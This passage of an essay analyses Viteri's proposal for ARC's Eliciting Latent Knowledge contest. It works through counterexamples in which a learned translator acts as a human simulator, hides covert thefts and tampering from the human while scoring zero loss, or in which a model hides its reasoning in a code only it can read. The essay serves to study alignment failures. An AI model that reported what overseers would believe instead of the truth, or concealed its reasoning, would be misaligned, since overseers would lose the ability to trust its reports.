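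Some of the ideas reappear in his later research on language models. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) study chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This reasoning often does not reflect how the model reached its answer, so they force all information from the question to pass through a text of limited length. The 2024 preprint of the same title defines such a model much as the contest entry does. An update function takes an observation and a state and returns a new state, and a policy predicts the next observation from the state alone, as Extract did. The abstract of another version, *Markovian Agents for Informative Language Modeling*, describes a sender as informative to the extent that it helps a receiver predict, which is close to the measure of success in the Game of Life experiment.

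This work does not test F, since the state is ordinary text and there is no separate human ontology to translate into. But it has the same risk that led Viteri to drop F′, which is that a model could hide its real reasoning in a code that only it can read. Viteri and colleagues report that, in practice, this is discouraged by a penalty for writing text to which the original model would have assigned a low probability, and by the kinds of solution that gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to find.

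## The submission against ARC's counterexamples

ARC required entrants to explain why their strategy would work in a world with all nine features on its list, or to argue that some of those features could not occur together. Viteri responds briefly to each feature, then adds several problems that ARC had not listed. ARC also advised anyone proposing a penalty that favours the direct translator to check it on at least one concrete case with all nine features. Viteri's submission contains no such case, so his answers mostly depend on what he expects training to do.

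### Complex and costly translations

Four of the features make the direct translator hard to find or slow to run. One is that the ontology mismatch may be so severe that the correct translation is extremely complex. Viteri replies that S_H is the machine's own simulation of the human, so the human's states are already in a format the machine uses. He accepts that the relationship between the two sets of states could still be arbitrarily complicated, but leaves that to "the sophistication of future ML learning algorithms". Better algorithms might well find a complicated map, but ARC worries that a simpler, dishonest map fits the training data equally well and that better algorithms would find that one too.

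The human's model may also be far simpler than the predictor's. Viteri expects F to merge many machine states into one human state, so that a move between two merged states leaves the human state unchanged. If no map makes the two graphs fit, he would accept the one with the smallest violations, which should match the human's predictions for some number of steps on average. He suggests this may be the best anyone can ask for. However, a map with a low average loss can still make rare errors. In the two-state vault, where each mistake adds 2 to the loss, a map that is wrong only about tampering has an average loss of 0.002 if tampering occurs once in 1,000 steps.

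F could also take longer to compute as the predictor grows, because a single human concept may depend on a fixed fraction of the predictor's variables. If the fraction is 1% and the predictor has a billion variables, F has to read ten million of them to determine whether the diamond is there, and ten times as many if the predictor grows tenfold. Viteri again answers that many machine states would share one translation, but that describes F's output and doesn't make F faster to compute.

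Finally, a huge predictor may have a short description, as when simple physical laws generate a simulation that takes a lot of computation. Viteri thinks this should make translation easier, because the machine's states then have a more compact representation. But a short set of laws doesn't imply a short translation. Even if the laws of physics fit on one page, someone would still have to work out which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond.

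### When simulating the human is easy

ARC also assumes that a human simulator can be quick, simple and good enough to handle any question a human interrogator would think of. It leaves open whether the designer of the algorithm could find a trick for generating harder questions, and Viteri offers one. In his proposal, the human is a model inside the AI, so training can put it in any state at any time. Another model could search for machine states where the two routes to a human state disagree, and F could train on those. This is active learning, in which the learner chooses its own examples. Viteri is right that random sampling might rarely reach the situations where the human's and the machine's models diverge most.

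But the search only helps if a dishonest map produces disagreements. The Alignment Research Center warned entrants to expect counterexamples where "you get what you train for", in which the model simply does whatever minimizes the loss. For Viteri's loss, it is easy to describe such a map. Suppose the machine's state always contains enough information to work out what the human currently believes, and let F_sim(m) be that belief. Then

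F_sim(Predict_M(m, o_M)) = Predict_H(F_sim(m), o_H)

The left side is what the human believes after the latest observation. The right side is what the human believed before that observation, updated on what the human saw. These are the same state by definition, so the loss is 0 everywhere and the search finds nothing to correct.

F_sim is ARC's human simulator written as an ontology map. Viteri refused to train F on simultaneous states in order to avoid it, yet his loss gives it a perfect score. This argument fails if the machine does not keep track of what the human believes. But ARC's predictor forecasts the video that the human will watch, so it has most of the information needed to track those beliefs.

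Another feature on ARC's list is that a model may be able to predict what the human will believe, including any mistakes, before it has worked out the truth. Viteri answers that his proposal bypasses questions by learning the translation directly. But F still has to produce a human state, and it may be able to compute the mistaken belief soonest.

### Covert theft in the two-state vault

The other three features concern tampering. The predictor may predict tampering when nothing looks suspicious to a human. Once the tampering is complete, there may be no action that reveals it. And undetectable tampering may have nothing recognizable in common with the detectable kind.

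Viteri's answer to the first of these problems relies on the shape of the human's graph. He expects a state in which tampering has occurred to have very different states around it than a state in which all is well. He argues that accidental resemblances should be rare because every state has an arrow for each possible observation, which makes the graph dense.

This might work if training could explore all those arrows, but the loss uses pairs of observations that come from the same world state, and a successful tamperer controls the human's half of each pair. For example, we can add an event to the two-state vault (this example is not from the submission) in which the machine is in state s and senses a theft while the human sees the normal picture. This could happen even if both watch the same video. *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* suggests that an AI could hide information for its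 own use inside harmless-looking footage.

Under the correct map, the machine moves to t, which F translates as Stolen. On the other route, F translates s as Safe, and a human who then sees the normal picture stays in Safe. The routes disagree, so the correct map costs 2. If F sends both machine states to Safe, the routes agree and the cost is 0. The costs of each event are:

| Map | Covert theft from s | Visible alarm | All-clear |
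|---|---|---|---|
| s to Safe, t to Stolen | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both to Safe | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Both to Stolen | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| s to Stolen, t to Safe | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Over all the data, the correct map has a lower loss than the all-Safe map only if covert thefts from s are rarer than visible alarms. With 50 alarms and 10 covert thefts, the correct map has a loss of 20 and the all-Safe map has a loss of 100. With 60 covert thefts, the correct map's loss rises to 120, while the all-Safe map's stays at 100. Viteri's active learning could make this worse. If F is already correct, the only disagreements left to find are covert thefts, so the search would add more of them to the training data.

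Viteri expected something like this. In his answer about tampering that resembles nothing detectable, he explains that training puts the human into a state of knowledge from which the next prediction will be right, rather than using the state the human would choose. When a human would be fooled in even a single step, he believes F would learn a "white lie", a false translation that still leads to the correct prediction.

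Sending both states to Stolen is a white lie in this sense. F translates s as Stolen before anything has happened, so a human who then sees the normal picture is still, correctly, in Stolen after the theft. But sending both states to Safe also removes the disagreement, and it hides the theft. The loss doesn't penalize a missed theft more than a false alarm, so which map has the lower loss depends only on whether all-clears or alarms are rarer.

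### A machine that knows more

The two-state machine is unusually favourable to Viteri because it uses t for both visible and covert thefts, so each visible alarm is evidence about where F should send t. If covert thefts need not resemble visible ones, the machine might have one state, v, for visible thefts and another, c, for covert ones. F could then send v to Stolen and both s and c to Safe. This map has a penalty of 0 on every event, however many alarms there are. The honest map, which sends c to Stolen, still has a penalty of 2 for each covert theft from s.

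One could reply on Viteri's behalf that the AI often expects the tampering. Suppose the AI enters a state w when it learns that a thief is about to install a perfect fake picture. The human might have a matching state, Warned, in which the diamond is safe but the next normal picture will be fake. A human who starts in Warned and sees the picture moves to Stolen, so the honest map incurs no penalty when the theft happens. This may be close to what Viteri meant by putting the human in the right state of knowledge.

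But the machine had to enter w at some point. If it did so because of a clue that a human would miss, the honest map sends w to Warned, while a human starting in Safe stays in Safe. The disagreement has only moved to an earlier step. In general, the honest map incurs a penalty whenever the AI reaches a conclusion that a human with the same knowledge would not reach from the human's own observations, and F_sim never incurs this penalty.

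Viteri was least confident about tampering that nobody can ever detect. He thought that such a sophisticated adversary would "land you in a very different part of human ...", which should let F separate the cases, but added, "I am unsure about this." Someone who knew about the adversary would be in a very different state. The Alignment Research Center imagines an army of tiny machines that replace everything in the room and fake the result of almost any experiment. If someone breaks an egg, the machines simulate the sound of the shell cracking and quickly make a yolk.

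Viteri had good reason to be unsure, because after such tampering the human sees only what an untouched room would show. In the two-state vault, the picture is normal at every step, and all four maps have a loss of 0 on pictures. F can then learn about the theft only from the step when it happens, where the correct map has a loss of 2.

### Whether F must be reversible

Viteri first asked for a reversible F, which maps each machine state to a different human state. This would solve the problem in the two-state vault, because it rules out the maps that send both states to Safe or both to Stolen, and the correct map never scores worse than the swapped one.

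The requirement cannot be met when the machine has more states than the human. If the human has only Safe and Stolen, for example, s, v and c cannot each have their own translation, and ARC allows the gap between the two models to be arbitrarily large. Even if the human has enough states, a reversible map can be false. F could translate s as "safe, with a clean vault door" and c as "safe, with a scratched vault door". Each machine state then has its own translation, but the human never learns about the theft. Viteri had dropped the second map, F′, because it allowed much the same trick.

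He also used reversibility to argue that F depends on the accuracy of the machine's predictions, even though both routes end in human states. If the routes always agree and F can be reversed, then

Predict_M = F⁻¹ ∘ Predict_H ∘ F

One can reproduce the machine's update by translating its state with F, letting the human update, and translating back with F⁻¹. If F maps different states to the same state, F⁻¹ does not exist and the argument no longer works.

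Viteri abandoned his original reason for the requirement in a passage on heat death, the hypothetical end of the universe in which nothing more can happen. He had worried that F could send every machine state to the belief that heat death has arrived. If no observation could change this belief, the two routes would always agree and the loss would be 0. He then realized that observations could change it, since someone who saw a sun would stop believing in heat death, and someone who saw random bits would suspect a simulation. Viteri wrote that a person who did have a belief that nothing could change would have "a broken epistemology", and that it would then make sense for F to be degenerate too.

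Viteri is right that a reasonable belief should not fit every possible observation. But a degenerate F only needs a belief that fits nearly all the observations in training. "The diamond is safe" fits every normal picture and every all-clear, so the rarer the alarms, the less the all-Safe map is penalized.

### Maps that fit equally well

Viteri also admitted that several maps can fit equally well. In his simplest example, both agents have the states Diamond and NoDiamond. If the arrows form the same pattern around both states, the correct map and one that swaps the states have the same loss. The alarm and the all-clear prevent this in the two-state vault.

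In his other example, the states of both agents are the integers, and every update adds 1. The map F(x) = x + k then fits perfectly for any integer k, since

F(x + 1) = x + 1 + k = F(x) + 1

Suppose each state is the number of diamonds in a vault that receives one more each day. A map with k = 100 would always overstate the number by 100 without incurring a penalty. The utility term would not help, because both routes end in the same human state and so have the same utility.

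Viteri assumes that connections between real states are dense enough to prevent exact ties. This seems plausible for his two examples, which depend on symmetry, but F_sim has zero loss without any symmetry. In February 2022, a commenter on the Alignment Research Center's contest post made a similar point about the problem in general. The commenter wrote that in the worst case, several maps from the predictor's state have zero loss, so one needs a prior belief about which is right, and suggested learning this prior from simple cases that humans can interpret.

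Work on causal abstraction provides further evidence that a good match may mean little. Researchers use this method to test whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. They look for a map between the network's internal values and the algorithm's variables under which changing either has the same effect on the output. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a map exists for any network and any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. In one experiment, the maps perfectly matched an algorithm to language models with random weights, which had not learned the task. The maps are all reversible, so requiring reversibility does not rule out false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports false matches even with linear maps, which are simpler but can join a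 direction that records one fact to an unrelated direction that controls the output. Both papers compare the effects of interventions instead of matching two agents' predictions, so the theorem does not apply directly to Viteri's loss. The 2025 maps also did badly on sentences containing names that were not in the training set, so testing on new data can expose some false matches.

### Self-reference and embedded agency

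Viteri also raises the problem of a belief like "my knowledge, observations and predictions are correct", where "my" refers to whoever holds the belief. F could copy it unchanged from the machine to the human, and neither agent's updates would alter it. Yet it might be true of the machine and false of a human whose camera has a fake picture in front of it. Viteri replies that the loss would still be high, because the machine's state also contains ordinary beliefs about the world, which the two agents would update differently. But a high loss does not by itself correct the copied belief, and a human's trust in the camera affects how they interpret every later picture.

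Viteri considered embedded agency a true counterexample. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so running Predict_M or Predict_H changes the world. For instance, the computer making the prediction might warm the vault and change the reading on a thermometer there. In that case, he wrote, there may be no consistent function for F to learn.

His alternative has no separate prediction functions. Each agent X is a function A_X from the state of the world to the agent's internal state, and the world's own transition function T determines what the agent does next:

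T_X(x) = A_X(T(A_X⁻¹(x)))

This means recovering the world state from the agent's state x, moving the world forward one step, and reading off the agent's new state. Training then looks for an invertible F that makes F(T_M(m)) and T_H(F(m)) as close as possible. Viteri also proposes measuring a thing's agency by how well it keeps its internal state constant, although a stone would score highly.

The formula requires A_X to be reversible. Viteri admits that this excludes abstractions that throw information away, but the consequences are more serious than he suggests. If A_H is reversible, the human's state determines the entire state of the world, including where the diamond is, so nobody could fool the human. F would also need no training, because F(m) = A_H(A_M⁻¹(m)) satisfies the condition exactly. The alternative therefore handles embedded agents only by ruling out the human ignorance that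 makes ELK a problem.

### ARC's published response

ARC does not seem to have published a counterexample to Viteri's proposal. Its final results post does not mention him, but two of its arguments are relevant to his work.

One of ARC's counterexamples concerns rewarding a reporter for helping a human predict future video. ARC objects that a human simulator's answers would be more useful for this than honest ones. The simulator forecasts the video first, so it can report what a human would believe after watching it. Someone with those beliefs will predict the footage well, even if the footage is fake. The same objection applies to Viteri's hope that F would put the human in a state that leads to correct predictions, if "correct" means matching what the human will see. ARC notes that this simulator needs more computation because it must forecast the video, but says a model may still be able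 to identify successful tampering before it knows the truth.

The other argument is about a strategy in which the predictor uses a model of human reasoning as a subroutine. The reporter translates the predictor's state into a human state, another AI draws conclusions as a human would, and the reporter translates the result back. An honest translation could save the predictor work, whereas a human simulator would have to do the human's reasoning itself before translating anything. ARC does not say who proposed this.

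In the Alignment Research Center's counterexample, the reporter describes a fictional world in which a computer in the corner runs a calculation that the predictor needs, and the computer's output determines what happens next. The human model works through that calculation and returns the answer, although the human states involved have almost nothing to do with the real world.

Viteri's discarded version with F and F′ also mapped from the machine's state to a human state and back, and hidden codes could exploit it in a similar way. ARC's strategy rewards saving computation, while Viteri's rewarded reproducing the machine's next state. In both, the human state could be false as long as what was mapped back was useful to the machine. Viteri's final version doesn't map back to the machine, so neither exploit would lower its loss.
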